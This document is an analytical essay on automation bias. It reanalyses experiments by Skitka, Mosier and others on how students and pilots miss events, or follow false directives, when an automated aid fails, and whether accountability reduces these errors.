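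This matters most for the quiet failures. People miss things in every kind of cockpit, and crews of older aircraft also reported skipped cross-checks. 44% of pilots overlooked a wrong altitude that the automation had loaded, but it is unknown how many would have overlooked one that they had dialled in themselves or that a human colleague had set. Turning the knob should help because the pilot has to attend to the number, but people are also bad at finding their own slips because they tend to see what they meant to enter. The case for automation bias would be strong if the comparison figure were 10% and weak if it were 40%.

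The comparison would not have been simple to design, because the automation's mistakes cannot occur without the automation. The researchers could have someone working for them set the wrong altitude in front of the pilot. If pilots missed this error as often as the automation's, the problem would be with checking anyone else's work, rather than computers in particular. If they caught it more often, that would suggest that something about the computer, such as its record of being right, contributed to the misses.

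The lack of a control group matters less for the false fire warning. Pilots don't shut down an engine when its readings are normal and there is no alarm, so the message clearly caused the shutdowns. It is uncertain whether the message's automated source mattered. Pilots might have reacted the same way if a flight attendant had called the cockpit to report flames from the engine, and believing that report would hardly be automation bias. The experiment did not include a false report from a person, so it cannot separate trust in computers from a general readiness to act on any report of fire.

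For unannounced events, Skitka and her colleagues supplied the missing comparison in an experiment with students.

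## Students working with and without an automated aid

Eighty Chicago undergraduates faced the same 100 events on W/PANES, and half of the students had an automated monitoring aid. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students using it missed the event about 41% of the time, while those without it missed only 3% of the same events. The students with the aid still got more right overall because it usually worked. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the experiment in 1999 as *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, and Skitka described the design and results in her final report to NASA.

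### The tasks and the aid

The W/PANES screen was divided into quarters. In the upper right, a circular target drifted, and the student used a joystick to keep the aircraft symbol lined up with it. This tracking task never paused and took the most constant attention. In the lower right, a pink square representing the aircraft crossed a map from left to right. When the square reached a red or blue triangle, called a waypoint, the student had to press the button of the matching colour, as if radioing a position report.

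The lower left quarter held gauges whose pointers moved continuously but nearly always stayed within the normal range. If one pointer entered a red zone, the student pressed the button for that gauge. If three entered red zones at once, the student pressed a single reset button instead. A gauge returned to normal by itself after ten seconds, and a student who had not responded by then had missed the event.

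The aid's messages appeared in the upper left quarter of the screen. They announced each event and named the button to press. Students without the aid had to find every event themselves.

Each student worked alone in a cubicle after hearing instructions and completing two five-minute practice runs with feedback. The eight trials that followed contained 22 waypoints, 56 single-gauge events and 22 events in which three gauges went red together. The researchers used twelve trial orders so that tiredness or practice would not affect the same events for every student.

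The aid handled 88 of the 100 events correctly. It failed to announce six, two of each type. On another six, it gave a directive that conflicted with the gauges or the map. For example, it might name a different button when three red gauges meant the student should press the reset button.

The researchers told the students that the aid was not completely reliable and could fail in both ways, but that the gauges and the map were always right. A student who noticed a conflict therefore knew which source to believe, while a pilot who sees a fire message and normal engine readings has to consider that a sensor may have broken.

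### Events the aid did not announce

Students without the aid had to detect all 100 events from the instruments alone, including the six that the aid did not announce to the other group. Their results on those six show how often people miss such events without an aid, a baseline that the experiment with solo pilots lacked. Both groups faced the same events on the same tasks, so the difficulty of the events cannot explain a difference between them.

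Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 1.6 to 2.9 events. If the students with the aid would have averaged 0.18 misses without it, the aid caused more than 90% of their misses.

One sentence in Skitka's report gives the aided students' accuracy on these events as 65%, but their average of 2.44 misses implies 59%, which agrees with the 41% miss rate that Aviation Today reported. The 65% is probably a mistake, since it matches the rate at which students followed the false directives.

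The researchers counted an unannounced event as missed only if the student pressed nothing, because pressing even a wrong button showed that the student had noticed something. Students without the aid scored 97% on these events but only 82% on the 88 routine events, which required the right button. Wrong buttons probably account for much of that gap. The six unannounced events may also have been easier than average, since only two of them involved a single gauge, the most common type among the routine events. The scoring rule applied to both groups, so it doesn't explain the difference between them, but the unaided students' 3% miss rate excludes wrong button presses.

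Skitka attributed the extra misses to reduced vigilance. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, cautioned against assuming that people who miss what a computer misses have become complacent. They described several other possible causes. For example, the computer's false alarms may leave a person short of time, or a person may see a warning sign but wait for the computer to confirm it before acting.

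In the student experiment, some misses may have come from students waiting for the aid. A gauge in the red zone is unambiguous, so students who saw one presumably knew what it meant. But a student who then waited for the aid to announce it could easily have used up the ten seconds, and the researchers would have counted a miss just as if the student had never looked. The aid also gave students another quarter of the screen to watch, which may have drawn some attention from the gauges.

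The comparison is not enough to support Skitka's conclusion that automation bias is unique to settings with automated aids, because no group worked with a person who called out the events. Students with a human partner who was right 94% of the time might also have stopped checking the gauges.

### False directives

Students followed an average of 3.92 of the six false directives, or 65%. There is no matching figure for the other group, because people can't follow a directive they never receive. The report gives results for 39 of the 40 students with the aid, and its percentages correspond to these counts:

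| False directives followed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1 | 2 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 9 | 9 |

Only one student resisted all six directives. The number followed varied among students more than chance would explain. If every student had followed each directive with the same 65% probability, about three of the 39 would have followed all six, and about four would have followed two or fewer. In fact, nine followed all six and ten followed two or fewer. Some students apparently checked the aid's messages fairly often, and others hardly at all.

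These errors are harder to excuse than the missed events. To catch an unannounced event, a student had to look at the right part of the screen within a few seconds. A false directive came with a message indicating where to look, and a glance at the gauge or the map would have shown that it was wrong. The students also had less reason than the pilots to act before checking, since nothing on the screen was as alarming as an engine fire.

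### When the aid would stop paying

The aid still did more good than harm in this experiment. The table breaks down the average number of correct responses. The figure for unaided students on the false-directive events is their total minus their other scores.

| Type of event | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 events the aid did not announce | 3.56 | 5.82 |
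| 6 events with a false directive | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The perfect score in the last column is suspicious because the same students got 18% of the routine events wrong. The researchers probably credited them with all six events because students without the aid could not have followed a false directive. If these students had scored 82% on the six events as well, their total would have been about 82.6, and the aid's advantage would have been about six events instead of five.

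Skitka observed that the students with the aid scored almost exactly 88%, the aid's own level of reliability. The match is a coincidence. The students lost about five points on events for which the aid had given them the right answer, and they gained nearly six by catching some of its failures. Their score therefore doesn't show that they simply followed the aid, although a student who obeyed every message and did nothing else would also have scored exactly 88%.

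The averages also give a rough idea of how unreliable the aid could become before students would be better off without it. On each event it handled correctly, the aid added

(83.03 − 71.85) / 88 ≈ 0.13 correct responses.

On each failure, it cost the students the extra unannounced events they missed plus the false directives they followed:

(2.26 + 3.92) / 12 ≈ 0.52 correct responses.

Let *f* be the share of events on which the aid fails. The gains and losses balance when

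0.13 × (1 − *f*) = 0.52 × *f*,

which gives a failure rate of about 20%. The aid in the experiment failed on 12% of events, so it came out ahead. Had it failed on 30 events out of 100, it would have gained the students about 9 correct responses on the other 70 and lost them about 15.

Students lost about 0.38 correct responses for each event the aid failed to announce and about 0.65 for each false directive. An aid that failed only by staying silent would break even at a failure rate of about 25%, and one that failed only by giving false directives at about 16%. On these numbers, a designer who has to accept some failures would do better to have the aid stay silent when a directive might be wrong.

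All of this assumes that students would behave the same way at any failure rate, which they probably wouldn't. Students whose aid failed on every fifth event would have more reason to check it, so each failure would lower their scores less, while students whose aid failed once in a thousand events might stop checking altogether. The scoring also makes the break-even rate uncertain. A stricter rule for the unannounced events would probably have lowered scores more for students without the aid than for those with it, because they responded to more of those events and so had more chances to press the wrong button. That would make the true break-even rate somewhat higher.

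Other experiments suggest that people can benefit from less reliable aids than this. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, combined twelve experiments that compared people working with and without an imperfect aid. They estimated that aids stop helping when their reliability falls below about 65%, close to the 70% that Wickens and Dixon found in 2007. The break-even reliability in the student data is 80%, just above the range of 39% to 72% that Rein and colleagues considered plausible.

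Neither threshold is a safe rule for designing a cockpit. Rein and colleagues' estimate is shaky because it combines tasks as different as baggage screening and helicopter flight, and only two of the twelve studies include any case of people doing worse with an aid. They also estimated from incomplete data that the student experiment showed no effect, but the totals in Skitka's report show an advantage for the aid of about half a standard deviation, usually considered a moderate effect.

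More importantly, the break-even calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. With the aid, students made about 11 fewer errors on the routine events and about 6 more on the events where it failed. If each error on those failure events did 1.8 times as much damage as an error on a routine event, the benefit would disappear. On an airliner the ratio could be far higher, because shutting down a working engine is much worse than answering a minor alert late. It could also be lower if the aid's correct alerts were the ones that prevented disasters. An airline cannot determine the ratio for its own aircraft by counting button presses.

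### What the students believed about the aid

Students with the aid did not track the moving target significantly better than students without it, and they found the experiment just as difficult, although designers often justify automation as a way to reduce people's workload. Both groups also reported trying equally hard. However, the questions about effort asked whether students had tried to track better and respond faster on every trial. A student could have tried hard to respond quickly to the aid's messages without trying to check them, so these answers are weak evidence against the idea that people rely on an aid to save mental effort.

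On average, the students underestimated the aid's reliability. They thought it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%, and that 82% of its directives were correct, when 94% were. Three students described the aid as completely reliable, but even they estimated that it sometimes failed. Most students who followed a false directive therefore seem to have known that the aid was fallible. Alberdi and colleagues found something similar among clinicians who used a computer to help them find signs of breast cancer on X-rays. The computer's mistakes affected the clinicians' decisions, and could do so even when the clinicians said they distrusted it.

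The questionnaire gave more support to the idea that people share responsibility with a computer and make less effort as a result. Skitka compared the students' answers with their errors:

| Answer given after the trials | Correlation with omission errors | Correlation with commission errors |
|---|---|---|
| The aid let me off-load responsibility | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| The aid helped me respond more accurately | 0.44 | 0.59 |
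| Estimated share of events the aid missed | −0.32 | −0.28 |
| Estimated share of wrong directives | −0.35 | −0.44 |

Students who felt they could hand responsibility to the aid made more errors of both kinds. The correlation was 0.66 among 39 students, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.43 to 0.81, so the relationship is unlikely to be due to chance.

The students were asked how often the aid had failed, and their estimates correlated negatively with their errors. Students who thought it failed more often therefore made fewer errors, although only the correlations for wrong directives were statistically significant. Skitka wrote instead that the students who considered the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, and she called the overall picture somewhat contradictory. The results are consistent if the correlations are read as showing that students who thought well of the aid relied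 on it more and made more errors.

The students answered the questionnaire after the trials, which makes it harder to tell what caused what. A student who kept checking the gauges would have caught more of the aid's failures and so given a higher estimate of how often it failed. A student who had left the monitoring to the aid might have recognized this only when answering the questionnaire. Testing whether a sense of responsibility prevents errors would require changing how responsible people feel before they start, as later W/PANES experiments on accountability did.

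### How far the results apply to pilots

The experiment shows that people can come to depend on an automated aid without years of experience with dependable automation. The students had first used the aid that day, had been told that it would sometimes fail, and had a more trustworthy source of information on the same screen. Long exposure may well strengthen pilots' tendency to depend on automation.

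The 3% miss rate cannot stand in for the pilots' miss rate without automation, which the pilot experiment did not measure. A wrong target altitude is not visibly wrong the way a gauge in the red zone is, so pilots without automation might miss far more than 3% of such errors. Subtracting 3% from the 55% of failures that the solo pilots missed could therefore overstate the effect of automation.

The students took part for course credit and faced no consequences for pressing the wrong button. General carelessness cannot explain the difference between the groups, since the students without the aid had no more at stake and missed almost nothing. But low stakes may have made it easier for the other students to leave the job to the aid. Pilots have much stronger reasons to check the aid, and they are trained to do it.

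On the other hand, the aid failed about once every five and a half minutes, far more often than a pilot would expect of a certified warning system. Students who caught a few of these failures had fresh reminders to stay alert. A pilot may go years without seeing a false engine fire warning, and so has little reason to doubt the next one. An experiment with students alone cannot show how these differences balance out, or whether pilots would do better or worse than the students on an equivalent task.

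Skitka next tried to find out why people follow false directives, using written scenarios that put the computer's recommendation and the gauge readings side by side.

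## Why wrong directives were followed: questionnaire scenarios and false memories

Skitka considered two explanations for commission errors. One, which she called "short-circuited analysis", is that people never check the other instruments. The other, "discounting", is that they check them but believe the automation anyway.

People may follow a wrong directive because they discount the gauges or because they don't check them. A questionnaire can separate these explanations by stating in each question what the computer recommends, what the gauges show and how often each is right, so that nobody has to check. People who discount the gauges should still favour the computer, while those who only fail to check should now follow whichever source is more reliable.

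Skitka borrowed this approach from research on biases in judgment. In one example, two travellers both reach the airport half an hour late. One learns that her flight left on time, and the other learns that hers left three minutes ago. Many people expect the second traveller to feel worse, although both have missed their flights. Similarly, preferring the computer when the gauges were just as reliable would reveal a bias.

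### Three scenarios and no preference for the computer

Seventy students answered the aircraft scenario, which Skitka modelled on the 1992 engine problem. They imagined hearing a loud bang and smelling smoke while the aircraft became hard to handle. The flight management system reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended turning that engine off, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Before going on, the students had to state correctly what each source recommended.

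The students then chose 18 times which engine to shut down. Each question gave the reliability of the computer and of the gauges, each as 90%, 80% or 50%, and said whether the nearest airport was near or far away. (Some passages of Skitka's report give the highest reliability as 99%.) She scored a choice +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. Every combination appeared equally often, so a student with no preference for either source should average about zero.

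Another 69 students answered a scenario about a car with an onboard computer, and 61 answered one about a nuclear power plant. The table gives Skitka's averages, with confidence intervals calculated from her figures.

| Scenario | Students | Average score | 95% confidence interval | Choices that followed the computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 70 | 0.01 | −0.07 to 0.09 | 50.5% |
| Car | 69 | −0.01 | −0.13 to 0.11 | 49.5% |
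| Nuclear plant | 61 | 0.04 | −0.12 to 0.20 | 52% |

None of the averages differs reliably from zero. In the aircraft scenario, most students followed the more reliable source, and the distance to the airport made no difference. That makes sense, because shutting down the wrong engine far from an airport is equally dangerous whichever source caused the mistake.

The aircraft result also counts against a slight preference for the computer shared by all the students. The computer was more reliable than the gauges in six of the 18 choices, less reliable in six and equally reliable in six. A student who always followed the more reliable source but sided with the computer in every tie would score

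(6 + 6 − 6) / 18 = 0.33.

If all the students had done this, the average would have been far above 0.09, the upper limit of the confidence interval.

A student who sided with the gauges in every tie would score −0.33. The two most common scores were 0.33 and −0.33. Skitka took these two peaks as a sign that some people systematically prefer automated information while others prefer gauges. But students without a strong preference could also have produced the peaks if they just wanted a consistent way to settle ties.

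Skitka also tested whether personality traits correlated with following the computer. Each scenario produced one significant but weak correlation (0.26 or 0.27), with a different trait each time: closed-mindedness, dislike of ambiguity and liking for order. She tested about ten traits per scenario, so even if none of them mattered, each scenario had roughly a 40% chance of producing at least one significant correlation. All three traits come from a questionnaire about how much people want a definite answer, which may be a sign of a real but small tendency.

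### The preference for acting

In the earlier experiments, the automation consistently recommended an action, while the other instruments usually implied that no action, or a different one, was needed. People might therefore have followed the automation because they preferred doing something to doing nothing, regardless of the source of the recommendation. In the aircraft scenario, both sources recommended shutting down an engine, so the students could not choose to do nothing.

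The car scenario tested this by switching which source, the computer or the gauges, reported a problem. Students in one group imagined driving home late at night when the computer announced that the engine was overheating for lack of oil pressure and told them to stop at once, but the gauges were normal. In the other group's version, the gauges showed the problem and the computer detected no fault.

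Students in both groups tended to follow the source that implied they should stop. Skitka's test statistics suggest that they stopped in about 60% of their choices. The preference was strongest when the two sources were equally reliable, but it also affected most choices where one was more reliable. The exception was when the computer was right only half the time and the gauges had the highest reliability, where students followed the gauges to the same extent whether the gauges implied stopping or driving on.

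Their preference also depended on the location. They favoured stopping in a safe, familiar neighbourhood but showed no clear preference in an unsafe part of town.

In the nuclear scenario, the risk of doing nothing varied between questions. One source indicated that the reactor was overheating and needed an emergency shutdown, while the other indicated that all was well. A shutdown could leave thousands of residents without electricity for hours. In some questions, failing to shut down an overheating reactor could release harmful radioactivity, while in others it posed no threat to health. Each source was either 90% or 80% reliable, which makes eight combinations in all, although Skitka's report mentions 18 choices here too.

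The students shut down the reactor 68% of the time when the computer recommended it (an average score of 0.36) and 69% of the time when the gauges indicated it (−0.38). They clearly preferred to act, and the source of the recommendation made almost no difference. The preference was stronger when radioactivity might escape. Judging by the test statistics, the students shut down the reactor about 74% of the time when there was this health risk and 62% when there was not.

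Skitka called this an "action bias", because people sometimes acted on the less reliable source. But reliability isn't the only thing that matters. Suppose a car's computer, which is right 50% of the time, reports engine trouble, and the gauges, which are right 80% of the time, show none. If trouble was as likely as not beforehand and the two sources make mistakes independently, the chance of trouble is

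(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 20%.

The engine is probably fine, but stopping is still the better choice if a ruined engine would be more than five times as bad as stopping, which it easily could be in a safe neighbourhood. The students also became less willing to stop when stopping was dangerous, and more willing to shut down the reactor when leaving it running was dangerous. Some of what Skitka called bias may therefore have been a sensible weighing of consequences.

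The preference for acting could help explain why the solo pilots shut down a working engine. The fire message called for action, while every other indicator implied that none was needed. Unlike the students, however, the pilots could spend a few seconds checking the other indicators before deciding.

A preference for acting can't explain every case in which students followed a false directive on W/PANES. When three gauges went red and the aid named the wrong button, students had to act whether they relied on the gauges or the aid.

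### Whether the pilots failed to check

Skitka concluded from the scenarios that people who follow false directives generally have not checked the other instruments. On this view, omission and commission errors are both failures of vigilance. She found this encouraging because designers and trainers might be able to help people notice more information, whereas a tendency to dismiss the gauges would be much harder to correct.

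Her conclusion is fairly convincing for the students who used W/PANES. They knew that the gauges and the map were always right, so a student who had noticed a conflict with the aid would have had little reason to side with it. The students given the scenarios couldn't miss the conflict, and they showed no inclination to side with the aid either.

The scenarios are weaker evidence about pilots, who aren't given reliability figures during an emergency. A pilot who sees a fire message and a normal engine temperature has to judge which is more likely to be wrong, and after years of accurate EICAS messages might suspect the temperature sensor. The questionnaires were poorly suited to detecting this kind of discounting, because they replaced people's own beliefs about computers and gauges with stated percentages. Students didn't favour a computer when they knew how reliable it was, but this leaves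 open whether people overestimate a computer's reliability when they have to judge it for themselves.

The format also made careful reasoning unusually easy. The students read that the aircraft's gauges contradicted the computer, then answered 18 nearly identical questions in which only the percentages and the distance to the airport changed, which made it obvious that the percentages mattered. They had no aircraft to fly, no deadline, and no consequences for a wrong answer. A pilot under time pressure might notice the same conflict and still follow the alarm.

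Evidence against discounting supports a failure to check only if nothing else could explain why pilots followed the wrong directives. The preference for acting is another possible explanation. People may also look at the gauges but misperceive or misremember what they show, and the solo pilots' memories gave some reason to suspect this.

### Signs of fire that never appeared

When Mosier and colleagues asked the solo pilots how they had made their decisions, 67% remembered at least one sign of fire besides the EICAS message in the false fire event, although the simulator had shown none. The researchers called this phantom memory. The percentage would fit 16 of 24 pilots, which would give a 95% confidence interval of about 45% to 84% for the true rate.

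These memories don't fit well with the idea that pilots deliberately discounted the gauges. A pilot who had seen normal readings and chosen to ignore them should have remembered normal readings. The remaining third, who reported no second sign, are harder to classify. Some may have checked the gauges and overruled them, while others may have acted without checking and described the event accurately afterwards.

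What the false memories show depends on when they formed. If a pilot checked an indicator before shutting down the engine but saw what the fire message had led them to expect, the misreading may have helped cause the error. If the memory formed afterwards, it played no part in the decision. Aviation Today reported that pilots thought a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Pilots who believed this would have had a motive to remember more evidence once they had shut down the engine.

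The briefing on the other fire indicators may also have contributed to the false memories, because it gave pilots trying to reconstruct the event a list of things that might have appeared. This could have made false memories more common in the simulator than on an airliner, although airline pilots learn the same list in training.

Phantom memory recurred in the 2001 experiment with two-pilot crews, even though each pilot had a colleague who had watched the same displays. Two crews reportedly left the engine available instead of shutting it down, and they correctly said that nothing else had indicated a fire. Perhaps they kept the engine because they had read the instruments accurately, but they also had no shutdown to justify and so had less reason to invent a second sign. Two crews are too few to show which explanation is right, and even a large number would not be enough unless the researchers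 knew what each crew had looked at.

### Readings that people opened but did not take in

In a different setting, researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology recorded which evidence students opened before accepting an automated aid's advice. The students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system, and the aid diagnosed its faults. To check a diagnosis, a student had to click on a reading, which then stayed visible for ten seconds, and the software recorded which readings each student opened.

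Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested 23 engineering students who had all been warned that their diagnostic aid could fail. When it finally gave a false diagnosis, 74% of them followed it. Of these students, 80% had not opened all the readings needed to check it. Earlier in the session, they had also opened an average of only 49% of the relevant readings, compared with 89% among the students who later caught the false diagnosis. This directly supports Skitka's view that people fail to check. But the other 20% of those who followed the diagnosis had opened every reading needed to prove it wrong.

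In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) found that such cases could be much more common. In their first experiment, 42 students used one of three versions of the aid, which gave 18 correct diagnoses before a false one. Eighteen of them followed the false diagnosis. Only one of 14 students who worked without an aid got the same fault wrong, so it wasn't especially hard to diagnose.

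| Experiment | Students with an aid | Followed the false diagnosis | Of these, had opened every necessary reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 23 | 74% | 20% |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 42 | 18 (43%) | 11 (61%) |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 88 | 11 (12.5%) | 5 (45%) |

Students who caught the false diagnosis spent much longer on the readings when they contradicted it. Those who followed it spent no longer than they had when the aid was right. Manzey and colleagues suggested that these students had checked the readings without paying attention to what they showed. Timing alone can't prove this, since a student who noticed the contradiction but quickly dismissed it would also not have slowed down.

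In the second experiment, the researchers therefore stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the false diagnosis, and asked which readings the student had opened and what they had shown. Of the 11 students who followed the diagnosis, six had not opened all the readings they needed. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Only one knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and he couldn't give a clear reason. Of the 77 students who rejected the false diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the necessary readings.

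Deliberate discounting was therefore rare in this experiment, which agrees with Skitka's scenarios. But her alternative, that people don't seek out other information, explains only about half of the errors. Some students never checked the readings, while others looked without taking them in, and Manzey and colleagues grouped both as effects of withdrawn attention.

Three of the four students who misreported the readings said the nitrogen flow was at its standard level, as the aid's false diagnosis would have led them to expect, when it was much lower. Simple inattention should produce blanks and random mistakes, but these mistakes all agreed with the aid. With only three students this could be a coincidence, but it suggests that the diagnosis influenced what they saw or remembered. Skitka had associated that kind of influence with discounting, since it means that automation changes how people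 interpret other information. Looking at the readings without taking them in therefore fits neither of her explanations neatly. The students obtained the evidence, so they didn't skip the check, but they couldn't have weighed and rejected a contradiction they hadn't noticed.

Her scenarios could not have revealed this. The students had to state correctly what the gauges implied before making any choices, which ensured that they had understood the contradiction.

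The misreported nitrogen flow also resembles the pilots' phantom memories. In both cases, people recalled evidence that supported what the automation had told them and what they had just done. The Berlin students answered immediately, which left less time for a memory to change, though they too had already committed to a decision. They also misreported a reading they had opened, while the pilots remembered signs of fire that had never been displayed.

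It is unclear whether the pilots looked at the engine readings before shutting down the engine. Manzey and colleagues cited an eye-tracking study in which pilots looked at the autopilot's mode display and still misjudged which mode it was in, so trained pilots can evidently look without taking in what they see. If that happened with the fire warning, telling the pilots to check the other indicators might not have been enough, because some of the Berlin students who followed the false diagnosis had checked everything they were supposed to.

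## Making people accountable for their performance

A remedy for automation bias would have to get people to check the aid and think about what they see. The Ames and Chicago researchers hoped that accountability would do both. People are accountable when they expect to have to justify their performance or decisions to someone else. Telling airline pilots that they would be held accountable did not significantly change their errors. In a later experiment, accountability reduced omission and commission errors among students, but only when they expected to have to justify their accuracy or overall performance.

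### Why researchers expected it to help

The idea came from research on how people judge one another. The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran many of the experiments in the 1980s, and Skitka worked with him on some of the research. In one experiment, published in 1983, participants reviewed the evidence in a criminal case and judged whether the defendant was guilty. Evidence they saw early influenced them more than evidence they saw late, which psychologists call the primacy effect, unless they knew from the start that they would have to justify their verdict. Learning this only after seeing the evidence did not remove the effect.

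A 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock, cited in Wilkins (2019), *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found that accountability usually helped most when people learned of it before deciding and did not know their audience. People who expect questions can look for weaknesses in a judgment while they are still forming it, but once they have committed themselves, they are more likely to look for ways to defend it. People who don't know what their audience thinks can't simply agree with it. They have to prepare for any objection, so they examine the evidence more carefully, especially whatever doesn't fit.

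An automated aid creates a problem much like the primacy effect. Its message often arrives first and may name both the fault and the remedy, but someone has to look for contradictory readings to find them. Cummings (2006) drew this parallel in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, but noted that the earlier experiments concerned judgments about people and involved no automation.

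Accountability might also stop people from leaving the work to the computer. In the first W/PANES experiment, the students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors. People who expect to explain their results should be less likely to feel that way. Wilkins distinguished responsibility, which is an obligation, from accountability, which is a readiness to explain oneself. For example, pilots are responsible for altitude on every flight, but they rarely have to explain how they checked it.

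However, Lerner and Tetlock noted cases in which accountability had no effect or made performance worse. In 1989, Tetlock and Boettger found that accountable people also gave more weight to irrelevant information. That is less of a concern when pilots are neglecting an engine gauge, but a pilot facing a fire warning has little time to consider every possible objection.

### An instruction that made no difference to pilots

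The researchers were already studying accountability in 1994, when Heers, Marchioro and colleagues presented *Automation and Accountability in a Low Fidelity Flight Task*, a one-page conference paper about a simple flight simulation. The researchers tested professionals in the 1998 experiment in which 25 airline pilots flew alone. They told some of the pilots that they would have to account for their performance, but this group did not make significantly fewer errors than the others.

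With so few pilots, only a very large effect would have been likely to show up. If the two groups had 12 and 13 pilots, an 80% chance of detecting a difference in the number of missed failures would have required a difference of about

2.8 × √(1/12 + 1/13) ≈ 1.1 standard deviations.

Each pilot could miss up to three failures. If missing one failure had no bearing on missing another, the standard deviation would be about 0.84, and the two groups would have had to differ by nearly one failure per pilot for the experiment to detect a difference. For example, the accountable pilots might have missed an average of 1.2 failures and the others 2.1. An instruction that prevented a quarter of the misses would be well worth giving, but this experiment would probably not have detected its effect.

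The false fire warning gives clearer evidence. If every pilot shut down the working engine, so did every accountable pilot. With 12 accountable pilots, the 95% confidence interval for the true error rate would run from about 74% to 100%. Accountability could still have protected a minority of such pilots, but most would have made the error anyway.

### Pilots who felt accountable

After finding no effect of the instruction, the researchers compared pilots by whether they reported having felt accountable for their performance and for how they dealt with the automation. Those who did were significantly more likely to double-check the automation against other cues, and they made fewer errors.

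All or nearly all of the pilots shut down the engine, so the difference in errors must have come mainly from the three quiet failures. Pilots who felt accountable may have been better at noticing a wrong altitude or radio frequency, but feeling accountable did little or nothing to keep them from acting on a false alarm.

The researchers did not assign the feeling of accountability, so the pilots who had it may have differed from the others in many ways. A conscientious pilot might both check the instruments and feel answerable for the result, without either causing the other. Checking could also have caused the feeling. Pilots who had caught the automation making a mistake would have had a good reason to feel accountable for supervising it, and pilots who had checked carefully would have found it easier to say that they had felt accountable all along. It is therefore uncertain whether the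 instruction failed only because it did not make pilots feel accountable, and whether a stronger one would work.

The researchers also made this comparison after the planned one had failed. Searching a set of questionnaire answers for anything related to errors is more likely to turn up a relationship by chance than testing one answer chosen in advance. The result is still a good reason to run another experiment, because checking and errors moved in the directions the theory predicts.

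The two pilot results are consistent with each other, even if feeling accountable prevents errors. Suppose the instruction raised the share of pilots who felt accountable from 40% to 60%, and feeling accountable made each of them miss one fewer failure. The instructed group would then miss an average of only 0.2 fewer failures per pilot. The researchers would have needed about 550 pilots to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

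An earlier conference paper gave a more optimistic account. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reported that, in a series of studies with two groups of people, participants who felt accountable for their accuracy or performance showed significantly less automation bias. Because this result rests on how accountable participants felt, it does not establish that accountability reduced the bias, despite the paper's title. The two groups were probably the pilots and students in the experiments that the researchers published in 1998 and 2000. If so, the paper adds no independent evidence.

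### What students had to answer for

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested the effect of accountability on 181 students using W/PANES. They divided the students into five groups. One group was not accountable. The other four each expected to have to justify something different: their overall performance, the accuracy of their responses, the speed of their responses, or their tracking of the moving target. The researchers used a second monitor to record how often the students checked the aid.

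Students who were accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors, but accountability for speed or tracking reduced neither. Because the researchers assigned what each student was accountable for, this is much better evidence of cause and effect than the comparison of pilots who did and did not feel accountable.

The speed and tracking groups are the most informative part of the design because they show that the benefit of accountability depended on whether checking the aid would help with what the students had to justify. If the students had improved simply because they felt watched or were nervous about having to explain themselves, all four accountable groups should have improved, and not all of them did. Checking the gauges takes time, so a student who has to explain slow responses has good reason to immediately press the button the aid names.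 A student who has to explain poor tracking has a reason to keep watching the target instead of the gauges and the map.

Later summaries have tended to omit this distinction. Cummings reported that social accountability reduced errors and improved overall performance, but did not mention the groups whose errors did not fall. The omission matters because an airline that held its pilots accountable for arriving on time, for example, could not expect them to check the automation more carefully.

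Wilkins quoted the 2000 paper's description of accountability as "pressure to attend to more information" and to combine it in more complicated ways. The researchers hoped accountability would have this effect. Students accountable for speed were also under pressure, but that pressure gave them no reason to seek more information.

The researchers concluded that omission errors resulted from reduced vigilance, and that people made commission errors both because they failed to take other information into account and because they believed the automated aid had better judgment. Deference to the computer plays a larger role in this explanation than it did in Skitka's questionnaire scenarios. The two results may be compatible, because the scenarios stated how reliable the computer was, while students using W/PANES had to judge for themselves how often the aid was right.

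This experiment was much larger than the one with pilots, but it could also miss moderate effects. With 36 students in each group, a comparison of two groups would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.66 standard deviations. In the earlier W/PANES experiment, a difference of that size would have been about one of the six events that the aid failed to announce. Accountability for speed or tracking could therefore have had a smaller effect, helpful or harmful, that the researchers did not detect.

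### Why students responded and pilots did not

One explanation is that pilots already feel accountable. They have licences to protect, undergo regular tests, and know investigators will examine their decisions after an accident. Students who take part for course credit have no such concerns, so telling them they will have to justify their accuracy changes their situation much more.

This is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation. The researchers were able to compare pilots who felt accountable with pilots who did not, and the feeling varied along with how much the pilots checked. The instruction may have added little to what each pilot already felt, but some pilots apparently could have felt more accountable. A pilot's ordinary accountability may also be too remote to affect routine checks. An investigator will ask about a missed altitude if it leads to a collision, but most skipped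 checks have no consequences, and nobody asks about them.

Another explanation is that the student instructions worked as performance goals. Students who were told they would have to justify their accuracy could also infer that the researchers cared about accuracy. They may have concentrated on it for that reason alone, without imagining the questions they would face or criticizing their own judgments in advance. Tetlock's theory predicts the most self-criticism when people don't know what their audience wants, but these students had a fairly good idea. The pattern across the groups fits the goal explanation at least as well as Tetlock's.

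To test whether the goal of accuracy alone could explain the improvement, researchers would need another group of students who were told that accuracy mattered most but that nobody would ask them to explain anything. If this group made as few errors as the students accountable for accuracy, the goal would be enough to explain the improvement. This matters in practice because setting a clear goal is easier than interviewing people about their performance.

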